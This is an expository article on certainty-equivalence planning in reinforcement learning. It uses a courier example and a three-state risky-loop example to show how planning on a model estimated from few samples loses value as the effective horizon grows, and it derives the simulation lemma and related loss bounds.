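# When exact planning on a model estimated from limited data gives a bad policy

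## Estimating a model and planning on it as if it were true

Reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent can learn to act well in a process it does not know in advance. One of its simplest methods is to estimate how the process behaves by counting what happened in a sample, and then compute the best behaviour for that estimate as though it were correct. Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, call this "arguably the most basic approach" to learning from a simulator. It works very well with plenty of data, but with too little, the best behaviour for the estimate can be poor in the real process. The possible damage grows with the weight that the agent's goal puts on rewards far in the future.

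### The decision process

The usual mathematical description of such a process is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s,a) for taking action a in state s, and a probability P(s′|s,a) that the next state will be s′. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, and rewards lie between 0 and 1.

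A courier has one van, which is either working or broken each Monday. If it is working, the courier can drive all week, for a reward of 1, or give up a day to have it serviced, for a reward of 0.8. A working van breaks down at the end of the week with probability 0.5 if it wasn't serviced that week and 0.1 if it was. If the van is broken, the courier earns nothing that week while a mechanic repairs it, and it works again the following Monday.

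A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. The value of a policy π from a state s is the expected discounted sum of the rewards that follow:

V^π(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

The discount factor γ is a number below one that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. An optimal policy has the highest value that any policy can reach, from every state at once, and every finite discounted MDP has one. The optimal values V⋆ satisfy the Bellman equation:

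V⋆(s) = maxₐ [ r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V⋆(s′) ]

where the sum runs over the possible next states. In words, a state is worth the immediate reward plus the discounted average worth of wherever the action leads, for the action that makes this total largest.

Let γ be 0.9 for the courier. A broken van is then worth 0.9 times as much as a working one, because a breakdown delays everything by a week. Let p be the probability that an unserviced van breaks down, and q the probability that a serviced one does. If the courier never services the van, a working van has value V = 1 + 0.9[(1−p)V + p(0.9V)], which simplifies to 10/(1 + 0.9p). If the courier always services it, the value is 8/(1 + 0.9q). With p = 0.5 and q = 0.1, the two values are 6.90 and 7.34, so the optimal policy is to service the van every week.

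### The estimated model and the plug-in policy

A courier who does not know p and q has to estimate them. Theorists usually assume that the rewards are known and only the transition probabilities are not. Estimating the rewards too would not change how the required number of samples grows, according to Kalyanakrishnan, Shah and Guguloth (2025), in *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL as an Application*. The natural estimate of a transition probability is the observed frequency:

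P̂(s′|s,a) = N(s,a,s′) / N(s,a)

Here N(s,a) is the number of times the sample contains action a in state s, and N(s,a,s′) is the number of those times that s′ came next. If a pair (s,a) has no observations, its next-state probabilities must be chosen another way. RL Theory's *Introduction*, a chapter of lecture notes on learning from a fixed batch of data, gives every next state equal probability.

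The estimated model is the MDP with P̂ in place of P and everything else unchanged. A hat marks any quantity in the estimated model. A policy that is optimal in this model is called the plug-in policy, π̂. It is also called the certainty-equivalence policy, because an agent certain that the estimate was true would choose it.

Suppose the courier has records of ten weeks without a service and ten with one. The van broke down in three of the unserviced weeks and one of the serviced weeks, so the estimated breakdown probabilities are p̂ = 0.3 without a service and q̂ = 0.1 with one. In the estimated model, never servicing the van is worth 7.87 and always servicing it is worth 7.34, so the plug-in policy never services it. In the real process, that policy earns 6.90, while the best policy earns 7.34.

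The difference, 0.44, is the planning loss. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, define it as the largest gap over all states:

planning loss = maxₛ [ V⋆(s) − V^π̂(s) ]

Both values in this formula are for the true MDP, so the estimated model affects the loss only by determining π̂. Jiang and colleagues also let the planner use a guidance discount factor, which can be smaller than the discount factor used to evaluate the policy. The loss is zero when the two discount factors are equal and the estimated model equals the true one.

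This loss comes entirely from the sample, so more computing time cannot reduce it. Policy iteration, an algorithm that alternates between evaluating a policy and switching to better actions, already finds an exactly optimal policy for the estimated model. Zurek and Chen put the number of steps at the order of SA·log(1/(1−γ))/(1−γ). A better solver could not extract more from the data, because, as *Exact Fast Batch Simulation for Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, the planning stage depends on the observations only through the transition counts.

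A larger error in the model also doesn't always cause a larger planning loss. With q̂ at 0.1, the courier services the van whenever p̂ is above about 0.403. An estimate of 0.4 is off by only 0.1 but causes the full planning loss of 0.44, while an estimate of 0.9 is off by 0.4 and causes none.

### Certainty equivalence in control theory

The idea of acting on an estimate as if it were certain is older than reinforcement learning, and it is optimal in its original setting of linear-quadratic problems. In these problems, the next state is a linear function of the current state and action plus random noise, and the cost is quadratic. The decision-maker can replace every unknown future quantity with its best forecast, solve the problem as if the forecasts were certain, and still get the optimal decision rule. QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence* credits this theorem to Herbert Simon in 1956 and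 Henri Theil in 1957. More noise raises the expected cost but does not change the rule. When QuantEcon raises the standard deviation of the noise from 0 to 3 in a one-variable problem, the coefficient in the optimal rule stays the same.

In *The Certainty Equivalence Property in Stochastic Control Theory*, Van de Water and Willems (1981) noted that the principle "replace random quantities by their means" is ambiguous. If a random quantity a is the square of b, one can insert either the mean of a or the square of the mean of b, and these generally differ. They gave a definition that does not depend on how the equations are written, and proved that the linear-quadratic problem with normally distributed noise satisfies it.

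The guarantee applies narrowly. *Certainty equivalence*, another set of lecture notes, gives a two-action problem in which acting on the mean can lead to nearly three times the minimum loss. More importantly, the Simon–Theil theorem assumes that the decision-maker knows the dynamics and is unsure only about the noise, whereas the courier is unsure about the dynamics.

In *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, Mania, Tu and Recht (2019) fit a linear model to data and then design the controller by "treating the fitted model as the truth". The resulting controller is not exactly optimal, but once the estimation error is small enough, the excess cost shrinks with the square of that error, so four times the data cuts the excess cost to about a quarter. A controller built to tolerate model error has a guarantee that holds at larger errors, and Mania and colleagues conclude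 that such robustness matters when uncertainty is moderate.

In the linear-quadratic case, a small estimation error raises the cost only very slightly, because the chosen action changes smoothly with the estimate and the cost is flat near its minimum. The courier's choice is discrete, so the loss is zero when p̂ is on one side of 0.403 and 0.44 when it is on the other.

### Two ways of getting the data

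The courier had ten weeks of records for each choice, a balance that real data often lacks. Theoretical work usually guarantees this balance by assuming a generative model, a simulator that returns an independently sampled next state for any state and action the agent queries. Querying every state-action pair n times gives nSA samples in total, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. Jamieson, in *Sample Complexity with a Generative Model*, describes this as the most favourable way to collect data and uses it as a baseline for what is statistically possible. Because every pair is sampled n times, any remaining loss comes from random variation in those samples.

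The idea goes back to 1998 and a dispute about whether learning a model is wasteful. Advocates of direct methods such as Q-learning, which estimates the values of actions without building a model, argued that learning an accurate model takes far more experience than learning a good policy. To compare the two approaches regardless of how well the agent had explored, Kearns and Singh, in *Finite-Sample Convergence Rates for Q-Learning and Indirect Algorithms*, assumed an idealised source of data that returns one sampled next state for every state-action pair at each call. Their indirect algorithm is the method described above, which counts transitions, estimates a model from the counts and plans on that model.

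Kearns and Singh found that the two approaches need roughly the same number of samples. They also found that, contrary to the premise of the dispute, the indirect method does not need an accurate model. With the other quantities held fixed, the number of samples per state-action pair has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of states. Most possible next states then never appear in the sample, so their estimated probability is zero. They call such a model "a terrible approximation to the true transition probabilities", but planning on it still yields a near-optimal policy.

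The other source of data is trajectories, which record the states, actions and rewards in order as someone follows a policy. The counts N(s,a) then depend on that policy and can be very uneven. A courier who has always serviced the van has no data on p, however long the records are. Kearns and Singh note that in some MDPs no policy could produce even coverage, because some states are hard to reach under any policy. Most applications supply trajectories, which is why Jiang and colleagues ran their main experiments on trajectories of ten random actions each, although they proved their theorems for n samples per pair. Poor coverage causes problems beyond the chance error that remains even with a generative model.

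### The effective horizon

γ determines how much future rewards matter, and a convenient way to express this is the effective horizon, H = 1/(1−γ). H is the sum of the discount weights, 1 + γ + γ² + …, because multiplying that series by 1−γ cancels every term except the first. Since rewards are at most 1, no policy can have a value above H. For the courier, H is 10.

H is roughly the number of steps that matter, but it is not a cut-off. The weights after the first H steps add up to γᴴ·H, which is a fraction γᴴ of the total. Since γ = 1 − 1/H, this fraction is (1 − 1/H)ᴴ, and it approaches 1/e, about 0.368, as γ approaches one. More than a third of the weight still lies beyond the horizon:

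| γ | H | Share of weight left after H steps | Steps until 1% is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.349 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.366 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.368 | 4,603 |

Another way to picture H is as a lifetime. A process that stops after each step with probability 1−γ lasts H steps on average.

Several other quantities, including the length of an episode, have names similar to that of the effective horizon H. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes tasks that last a fixed number of steps, tasks that end on reaching a terminal state, and tasks that go on indefinitely with discounted rewards. Only the discount factor determines H. A stock-control task in Poupart's *Markov Decision Processes* (2025) never ends, but its discount factor of 0.999 gives it an effective horizon of 1,000 steps. Papers on fixed-length tasks instead write H for that length, which Jamieson treats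 as roughly equivalent to 1/(1−γ) when comparing results for the fixed-length and discounted settings.

Search depth is the setting that controls how many steps ahead a planning program looks. Programs that search a tree of possible futures often set it to 1/(1−γ), as Jiang and colleagues remark, so the two are easy to confuse. Exact planning has no search depth, because a solution of the Bellman equation accounts for the infinite future.

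The truncation length is the number of steps after which the rest is small enough to drop, so it depends on what counts as small. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, allow at most a fraction η of the discount weight to remain, which takes ln(1/η)/ln(1/γ) steps, rounded up. For γ close to one this is about H·ln(1/η), and the last column of the table gives it for η = 0.01. The RL Theory lecture notes set the tolerance in units of reward instead. Leaving out at most ε of reward takes ln(1/(ε(1−γ)))/ln(1/γ) steps, or 917 for γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01. Both sources call their quantity the effective horizon, although with γ = 0.99 and η = ε = 0.01 the first is more than four times H and the second more than nine times.

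The most confusing overlap in terminology is with *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023), where "effective horizon" measures how hard a deterministic task of fixed length is for an agent that explores at random. The definition uses an algorithm that tries every sequence of k actions and judges each by the average result of m random continuations. The effective horizon is the smallest k + log_A(m) for which this algorithm finds an optimal policy at least half the time, where A is the number of available actions. Its value depends on where the rewards are. If only one sequence of actions earns a reward, it is about as long as the task. If every correct action earns an immediate reward, it stays close to one step, apart from logarithmic terms. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, it is at most 10.2. This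 measure differs from the discount-based horizon 1/(1−γ), which is infinite in this paper because γ = 1.

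## A three-state example in which twenty samples are not enough

The courier's planning loss was only 0.44, partly because a broken van works again a week later. The loss can be much larger when a bad outcome is permanent. The following invented example has three states and one unknown probability.

In the start state, the agent chooses between two actions, "safe" and "risky". The safe action gives a reward of 0.5 and leads to a second state, where the agent receives 0.5 at every step forever. The risky action gives a reward of 1. With probability 1−q the agent then stays in the start state and can choose again, and with probability q it moves to a third state, where it receives 0 forever. The agent knows everything about the process except q.

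### The value of taking the risk

The safe action is worth 0.5H, because it earns 0.5 at every step and the discount weights add up to H. Let V be the value of choosing the risky action every time. The agent earns 1 now and has a chance of 1−q of being back in the same position one step later, while a fall adds nothing. So

V = 1 + γ(1−q)V

and solving for V gives

V = 1/(1 − γ + γq) = H/(1 + γqH).

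The risky action is therefore better than the safe one when γqH < 1, or equivalently when q < 1/(γH). Plans that switch from the risky action to the safe one need no separate analysis, because the start state is the same each time the agent returns to it, so the same action is best on every visit.

Theorists often use a loop of this kind to show how hard learning can be. RL Theory's *Sample complexity in finite MDPs* derives the same value for a loop with no safe alternative, writing it as 1/(1−γp), where p is the probability of staying. Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, built a family of processes from such loops. They explain that repeated returns to the same state can turn a small estimation error into a large loss, especially when γ is close to one.

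Let γ be 0.99 and q be 0.05, so that H is 100. The safe action is worth 50, and the risky action is worth 100/5.95, or about 16.8. An agent that keeps taking the risk lasts 20 steps on average, so even without discounting it would earn only 20.

### Twenty samples without a fall

Suppose the agent samples the risky action twenty times from a generative model and estimates q as the fraction of samples that end in a fall. The probability of seeing no falls is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, which is almost as high as the 0.38 probability of seeing exactly one.

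With no falls in the sample, q̂ is zero. In the estimated model, the risky action then earns 1 per step forever and is worth 100, twice as much as the safe action. The plug-in policy therefore takes the risky action at every step. Its true value is 16.8, so the planning loss is 33.2, about a third of the highest value possible with this discount factor.

A single fall in the sample would have prevented the mistake by raising q̂ to 0.05, well above the break-even point of 1/(γH) = 0.0101. The agent therefore chooses correctly with probability 0.64 and loses 33.2 with probability 0.36, an average loss of 11.9.

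The value of 100 does not show the danger either. *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces* (2026) proves that the optimal value in an estimated model can fail to be a lower bound on what its policy actually earns. This can happen at any finite sample size if the required confidence is above 75%.

*Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events* (Frank, Mannor and Precup, 2008) studies this kind of problem in settings such as a failing network link, a gust of wind that rolls a robot over, and sudden turmoil in a market. Its definition of a rare event requires a large effect on value, because an infrequent event may not matter. The remedy is to make the event more common in a simulator and give each occurrence less weight. For example, if the simulator raised the chance of a fall from 0.05 to 0.5, each fall would count a tenth as much.

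This method helps an agent learn how much harm a rare event does, but it would not help here because Frank and colleagues assume that the true probability of the event is known, and q is the only thing the agent in the example does not know.

### The same sample with other discount factors

If γ is 0.9 instead of 0.99, H is 10 and the break-even point rises to 0.111. With q still at 0.05, the risky action is now better, with a value of 6.9 against 5 for the safe one. A sample with no falls still gives the wrong estimate, q̂ = 0, but planning with that estimate now selects the better action, so the error does not lower the policy's value.

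The plug-in policy can still make the opposite mistake. If three or more of the twenty samples are falls, q̂ is at least 0.15 and the safe action looks better. This happens with probability about 0.08 and results in a loss of 1.9. The average loss is 0.14, about one eightieth of the average loss when γ is 0.99.

Raising γ to 0.999 has the opposite effect. The chance of seeing no falls is still 0.36, since it does not depend on γ. But the safe action is now worth 500 and the risky one only 19.6, so the same mistake reduces the value by about 480.

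| γ | Samples | Better action | Sample that misleads the agent | Probability | Planning loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | Risky | 3 or more falls | 0.08 | 1.9 |
| 0.99 | 20 | Safe | No falls | 0.36 | 33.2 |
| 0.99 | 100 | Safe | 0 or 1 fall | 0.04 | 33.2 |
| 0.999 | 20 | Safe | No falls | 0.36 | 480.4 |

With 100 samples and γ = 0.99, the probability of a wrong choice drops to about 0.04. Most of that probability comes from datasets with exactly one fall. These give a q̂ of 0.01, just below the break-even point, so the risky action is worth 50.25 in the estimated model and the safe one 50. In the true model, choosing the risky action loses 33.2 relative to the safe one.

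The probability of a wrong choice tends to fall as n grows, but it can rise temporarily. With 98 samples, one fall gives a q̂ of 0.0102, which is just enough to make the agent choose safety. It therefore chooses wrongly only if the sample contains no falls, which has probability 0.007. With 100 samples, one fall is no longer enough, and the probability of a wrong choice rises to 0.037.

### Comparing the number of samples with the horizon

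Sampling is likely to lead to a bad policy here only if the n samples are likely to miss the fall and taking the risk is a mistake. The probability that n samples contain no falls is (1−q)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−nq) when q is small. This is about 0.37 when q is 1/n and 0.05 when q is 3/n, so the samples are likely to miss the fall only if q is below roughly 1/n. Taking the risk is a mistake only if q is above 1/(γH), or roughly 1/H. Both conditions can hold only if q lies between roughly 1/H and 1/n, which requires n to be smaller than about H.

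The cut-off is gradual. For γ = 0.99, the table below gives the most damaging value of q at each sample size, meaning the one that maximises the probability of seeing no falls multiplied by the resulting loss.

| Samples (n) | Most damaging q | Probability of no falls | Loss if there are none | Average loss from such samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.045 | 0.63 | 31.7 | 20.0 |
| 20 | 0.033 | 0.51 | 26.5 | 13.6 |
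| 50 | 0.022 | 0.32 | 18.8 | 6.1 |
| 100 | 0.017 | 0.17 | 13.2 | 2.3 |
| 500 | 0.012 | 0.002 | 4.1 | 0.01 |

When n is well below H, the wide range between 1/H and 1/n includes values of q low enough that the sample can easily miss the fall, but high enough that missing it greatly reduces the return. As n grows, the most damaging q moves towards the break-even point, where the two actions are worth the same and a wrong choice loses little. When n is five times H, missing the fall completely is no longer a serious concern.

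The same threshold appears in general results about the plug-in policy. Its loss is at most of order √(H³/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. Zurek and Chen (2024) point out in *The Plug-in Approach for Average-Reward and Discounted MDPs* that such a bound is informative only if it is below H, since no policy can lose more than H. That requires n to be at least about H. They also describe a process with H = n² in which a sample can miss a transition of probability 1/n, and the plug-in policy then loses at least a fifth of H.

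A sample smaller than H can be enough in some processes. With q at 0.05 and γ at 0.99, H is 100, but 59 samples bring the chance of a wrong choice below 5%. Here q is five times 1/H, so a small sample is likely to include a fall. Comparing n with H describes what can go wrong when q could take any value.

### Whether another method could do better

Plug-in planning assigns zero probability to a fall if none occurs in the twenty samples. A more cautious planner would still allow for a fall and choose the safe action, which avoids the loss of 33.2 if q is 0.05.

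But q could also be 0.001. The risky action would then be worth 91, and choosing the safe action would lose 41. Twenty samples without a fall would have a probability of 0.98. The agent sees the same data in both cases, so it has to make the same decision.

If a method always chooses the risky action on this evidence, its average loss from such samples is 11.9 when q is 0.05. If it always chooses the safe action, the average loss is 40.2 when q is 0.001. Choosing at random, with about a 77% chance of the risky action, minimizes the larger of the two losses and makes both 9.2. No method that uses these twenty samples can get below 9.2 in both cases, so most of the plug-in policy's average loss of 11.9 is due to the small sample. Real prior knowledge, such as a reason to think that q is at least 0.02, would change this by ruling out q = 0.001, the case in which the safe action leads to a large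 loss.

*Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2020) concludes more generally that no method can guarantee a policy better than a random guess with fewer than about H samples per state-action pair. Earlier theory had left open what was possible between H and H² samples per pair. The paper shows that planning on an estimated model achieves the best possible rate in that range if the rewards are changed by tiny random amounts to separate nearly tied policies.

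### When there are many more samples than steps in the horizon

With γ = 0.99, q = 0.05 and 1,000 samples, the expected number of falls is 50. The agent would choose the risky action only if it observed ten or fewer, which has a probability of less than one in a billion.

The remaining mistakes occur when q is close to the break-even point of 0.0101. If q is 0.012, the risky action is worth 45.7 and the safe one 50. With a thousand samples, the agent still chooses the risky action about 35% of the time, but the loss is only 4.3. With 10,000 samples, it seldom makes that mistake, though if q is 0.011, it still chooses wrongly about 21% of the time, for a loss of 2.1.

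The size of these losses depends on how steeply the value changes with q. Differentiating the formula in RL Theory for the loop gives a slope of γV², where V is the value of always taking the risk. At the break-even point V is 50, so the slope is about 2,500. With 10,000 samples, the typical error in q̂ near that point is about 0.001, which changes the value by about 2.5.

For a general H, the break-even q is about 1/H, so the typical error in q̂ is about 1/√(nH). The slope at that q is about H²/4. Multiplying the error by the slope gives about √(H³/n)/4, which has the same dependence on H and n as the general bound. Halving the typical loss takes four times as many samples.

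Kearns and Singh found that a model can miss most of the possible next states and still give a good plan, yet in this example missing one next state lowers the plan's value by a third of H. The two results are consistent because the effect of a missed transition depends on the number of samples relative to the horizon. Leaving out the fall raises the estimated value of the risky action by a fraction γqH/(1+γqH) of H. A transition that n samples are likely to miss has a probability q of about 1/n or less, so this fraction is at most about H/n when n is much larger than H. With twenty samples and a horizon of 100, leaving out a fall with a probability of 0.05 raises the estimate by 83% of H. With 10,000 samples and the same horizon, leaving out a fall with a probability of 1/10,000 would raise it by about 1% of H.

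## How an error in the transition probabilities grows into a loss of value

In the three-state example, estimating the probability of a fall as 0 instead of 0.05 raised the apparent value of the risky action from 16.8 to 100. An exact formula relates errors in the transition probabilities to errors in value for any policy in any finite MDP.

### The value-difference identity

Fix a policy π. Let P_π be the matrix of its transition probabilities, with a row for each current state and a column for each next state, and let r_π be the list of its immediate rewards. In both the true MDP and the estimated model, the value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state:

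V^π = r_π + γP_πV^π

V̂^π = r_π + γP̂_πV̂^π

Subtract the lower equation from the upper one, then add and subtract γP_πV̂^π on the right. The result is

V^π − V̂^π = γP_π(V^π − V̂^π) + γ(P_π − P̂_π)V̂^π.

The difference V^π − V̂^π now appears on both sides. Solving for it, with I as the identity matrix, gives the value-difference identity:

V^π − V̂^π = γ(I − γP_π)⁻¹(P_π − P̂_π)V̂^π

Many authors call this identity, or the bounds that follow from it, the simulation lemma. Lobel and Parr (*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, 2024) trace the lemma to work on exploration by Kearns and Singh (*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, 2002).

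The right-hand side is easiest to read from right to left. V̂^π lists the value of each state in the estimated model. Multiplying it by P_π − P̂_π gives, for each state, the error in the average value of the next state caused by using the estimated probabilities. The factor γ discounts this error because the next state is one step away. The result, γ(P_π − P̂_π)V̂^π, is the one-step error, meaning the error in value from using the estimated probabilities for a single step.

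The inverse matrix (I − γP_π)⁻¹ equals the sum I + γP_π + γ²P_π² + …. Its entry for states s and s′ is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ when the agent starts in s, where a visit after t steps counts as γᵗ. Each row adds up to H = 1/(1−γ), so multiplying a row by 1−γ gives a probability distribution, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* notes. The error in a policy's value is therefore the sum of the one-step errors in all states, each weighted by the expected discounted number of visits to that state.

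In the three-state example, only the start state has a one-step error. The estimated model leaves out a 5% chance of moving from this state, whose estimated value is 100, to a state worth 0. This makes the average next value too high by 5, or 4.95 after discounting. An agent that always takes the risk makes 16.8 discounted visits to the start state. Multiplying 4.95 by the number of visits gives 83.2, which equals the gap between the estimated value of 100 and the true value of 16.8.

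RL Theory also gives the identity with the two models exchanged. The visits are then those in the estimated model and the values are the true ones:

V^π − V̂^π = γ(I − γP̂_π)⁻¹(P_π − P̂_π)V^π

In the estimated model the agent never falls, so it makes 100 discounted visits. The true value of the start state is 16.8, and 5% of that, discounted, is 0.832. The product of 100 and 0.832 is again 83.2. Each version of the calculation takes one factor from the true MDP and the other from the estimated model. Taking both from the estimated model would give 100 × 4.95 = 495, but no value in this MDP can exceed 100.

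### Why transition errors gain two factors of H

Let δ be the largest amount of probability that the estimate assigns to the wrong next states, over all state-action pairs. This is half the sum of the absolute errors for a pair, because any probability missing from one next state must turn up at another. Values lie between 0 and H, so misplacing δ of the probability changes the average next value by at most δH. The discounted visits add up to H. Multiplying the two gives

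|V^π(s) − V̂^π(s)| ≤ γδH².

One factor of H comes from the agent repeatedly encountering the same wrong probabilities, and the other comes from using those probabilities to weight values that can be as large as H.

An error in the rewards is multiplied only by the factor for repetition, H. If every estimated reward is wrong by at most ρ, each visit adds at most ρ to the error, for a total of at most ρH. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) gives the terms for reward and transition errors in a standard lemma, and *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes from them that reward errors are mild compared with transition errors. This is also why estimating the rewards does not change how the required number of samples grows.

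The three-state example shows that the error in value can grow with H². If the true probability of a fall is a small δ and the estimate is 0, the estimated value of always taking the risk is too high by γδH²/(1 + γδH), which is close to δH² when δH is much smaller than 1. The table compares an error of 0.0001 in this probability with an error of 0.0001 in the reward for the risky action when the agent never falls.

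| γ | H | Value error from the reward | Value error from the fall probability | γδH² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 90.8 | 99.9 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 1 | 5,000 | 9,999 |

Lengthening the horizon from 10 to 100 multiplies the effect of the reward error by 10 and that of the transition error by about 100. To guarantee that every policy's estimated value is within ε of the truth, the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* requires the absolute errors in the transition probabilities for each state-action pair to sum to at most ε/H². With a horizon H of 100 and a tolerance ε of 1, this limit is 0.0001.

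In the last row of the table, the value error is only half of γδH². Lobel and Parr explain why the simple bound is too high when δH is large. The usual proof lets the estimate misplace a further δ of the probability at every step, so that after enough steps it has misplaced more than all of it. They instead follow the overlap, meaning the probability that the true and estimated processes still place on the same states. At least a fraction 1−δ of the overlap survives each step, so at least (1−δ)ᵗ remains after t steps. Only the rest can contribute to the error:

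Σ γᵗ[1 − (1−δ)ᵗ] = γδH²/(1 + γδH)

This bound never exceeds H, and it is the best possible because Lobel and Parr found a pair of processes that reaches it. In one, the agent stays in a state with reward 1 forever. In the other, it leaves that state with probability δ at each step and earns nothing afterwards. The risky action has the same structure, so its value error has the same formula. When the model misses a fall that has probability 0.05, the simple bound is 495 and the tight one is 83.2.

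Lobel and Parr also interpret the error as a change in the discount factor. A chance δ of a permanent fall lowers the effective discount factor from γ to γ(1−δ), so an agent that overlooks this chance plans as if its horizon were longer than it is.

### Acting greedily on approximate values

So far the policy has been the same in both models. The planning loss instead compares two policies in the true MDP, the optimal policy π⋆ and the plug-in policy π̂. An older method of bounding this loss first uses the error in the model to bound the error in the optimal values, then uses that to bound the loss.

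The identity does not directly cover the optimal values, since π⋆ and π̂ may choose different actions. RL Theory uses a more general tool, the residual bound. Let T̂ be the operation that takes a list of values v and returns the right-hand side of the Bellman equation in the estimated model:

(T̂v)(s) = maxₐ [ r(s,a) + γ Σ P̂(s′|s,a) v(s′) ]

Applying T̂ to two different lists shrinks the largest gap between them by at least a factor of γ, because neither averaging nor taking the maximum can widen the gap. The estimated optimal values V̂⋆ are the one list that T̂ leaves unchanged. Write ‖·‖ for the largest absolute entry. Then

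‖V̂⋆ − V⋆‖ ≤ ‖T̂V̂⋆ − T̂V⋆‖ + ‖T̂V⋆ − V⋆‖ ≤ γ‖V̂⋆ − V⋆‖ + ‖T̂V⋆ − V⋆‖,

and therefore ‖V̂⋆ − V⋆‖ ≤ H‖T̂V⋆ − V⋆‖. The quantity on the right is the residual, the amount by which the true optimal values fail to satisfy the estimated Bellman equation. They do satisfy the true equation, so the residual is at most the largest one-step error, γδH. The optimal values are then wrong by at most γδH², the same bound as for a fixed policy.

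The next stage bounds the loss of a greedy policy, which takes the action that maximizes the immediate reward plus the discounted average of approximate next-state values. Singh and Yee proved in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* (1994) that this policy loses at most 2γεH if the approximate values are within ε of V⋆ in every state.

The proof starts with the state where the loss, L, is largest. In that state, the greedy action b has an estimated value at least as high as that of the optimal action a, and each estimate is wrong by at most γε. So b is worse than a by at most 2γε if the agent acts optimally afterwards. But the agent keeps acting greedily, which adds at most γL to the loss. Hence L ≤ 2γε + γL, which gives L ≤ 2γεH. In Singh and Yee's interpretation, the agent can lose about twice the approximation error at every step.

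A small example comes close to this limit. Suppose there are two states, left and right, and at every step the agent chooses which one to enter next. Going right gives a reward of 0.5 and going left gives 0.31. With γ = 0.99, the best policy always goes right, and both states have a value of 50. Now suppose the approximate values are 50.1 for the left state and 49.9 for the right one, so each is wrong by 0.1. Going left appears to be worth 0.31 + 0.99 × 50.1 = 49.909, and going right appears to be worth 0.5 + 0.99 × 49.9 = 49.901. The greedy policy therefore goes left every time, and its value is only 31, a loss of 19. Singh and Yee's limit for an error of 0.1 is 19.8.

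In this example the agent knows where each action leads, as Singh and Yee's result for state values requires. A planner with an estimated model doesn't know this, so the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose a red button leads to a state worth 100 and a blue button leads to a state worth 0, but the estimated model swaps where the two buttons lead. The starting state is worth 99 in both models and the other two states keep their values, so V̂⋆ equals V⋆. The plug-in policy still presses the blue button and loses 99. *Policy Error Bounds for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Factored Linear Models* (Ávila Pires and Szepesvári, 2016) proves in general that a small difference between the two optimal value functions does not limit the loss, although some earlier work had used that difference to measure the quality of a model.

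Comparing action values can reveal model errors that comparing state values misses. The optimal action value Q⋆(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a once in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It depends on where a leads, so swapping the outcomes of two actions can change it even when the optimal value of the state stays the same. Singh and Yee show that if the estimated action values are all within ε of Q⋆, a policy that always picks the action with the highest estimate loses at most 2εH in value, where H = 1/(1−γ) is the effective horizon and γ is the discount factor.

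The residual bound also implies that the estimated action values are within γδH² of the true ones. Multiplying this error by Singh and Yee's factor gives a planning loss of at most 2γδH³. RL Theory derives its first bound on the plug-in policy this way. The lecture notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* (2023) combine the same two results for a general approximate value function and remark that Singh and Yee's bound is probably loose.

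### Comparing both policies within one model

The third factor of H is avoidable for the plug-in policy. Start from the planning loss in some state and insert the values of both policies in the estimated model:

V⋆ − V^π̂ = (V^π⋆ − V̂^π⋆) + (V̂^π⋆ − V̂^π̂) + (V̂^π̂ − V^π̂)

The left bracket is the evaluation error of the true optimal policy, positive if the estimated model undervalues it. The right bracket is the evaluation error of the plug-in policy, positive if the estimated model overvalues it. The middle bracket compares the two policies within the estimated model. It can't be positive, because exact planning makes π̂ optimal in that model. A planner that stopped early might return a policy slightly worse than the best one in the estimated model, and this bracket could then be as large as that shortfall.

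In the three-state example with twenty samples and no falls, the optimal policy takes the safe action, whose value does not depend on q, so its evaluation error is zero. In the estimated model, the optimal policy is worth 50 and the plug-in policy is worth 100, so the middle bracket is −50. The plug-in policy's evaluation error is 83.2. The three terms add up to 33.2, the planning loss found earlier.

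Since the middle bracket only helps, the loss is at most the sum of two evaluation errors. Each of them concerns a single policy in two models, so the value-difference identity applies and neither can exceed γδH²/(1 + γδH). The planning loss is therefore at most

2γδH²/(1 + γδH).

Mastin and Jaillet's *Loss Bounds for Uncertain Transition Probabilities in Markov Decision Processes* derives the same bound by working backwards in time. If the estimated values one step ahead are wrong by at most f, the values now are wrong by at most γ[δH + (1−δ)f]. On the misplaced probability δ, the error can be as large as the whole range of values, H, and the remaining 1−δ carries over the existing error. Repeating this step indefinitely bounds the error in one policy's value, and the loss depends on the errors for two policies.

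The factor of 2 is also realistic. Suppose the start state of the three-state example offers two risky actions, A and B, which both give a reward of 1, and no safe one. A never leads to a fall, and B leads to one with probability 0.002. The estimated probabilities are 0.001 for A and very slightly less for B, so both are wrong by about 0.001. With γ = 0.99, the plug-in policy always takes B and has a value of 83.5, while always taking A would give 100. Both actions are worth about 91 in the estimated model, which is 9.0 too low for A and 7.5 too high for B. The loss of 16.5 is the sum of these two errors. The bound from the split is 18.0. The bound with three factors of H is 1,980, about twenty times the most that any policy could lose.

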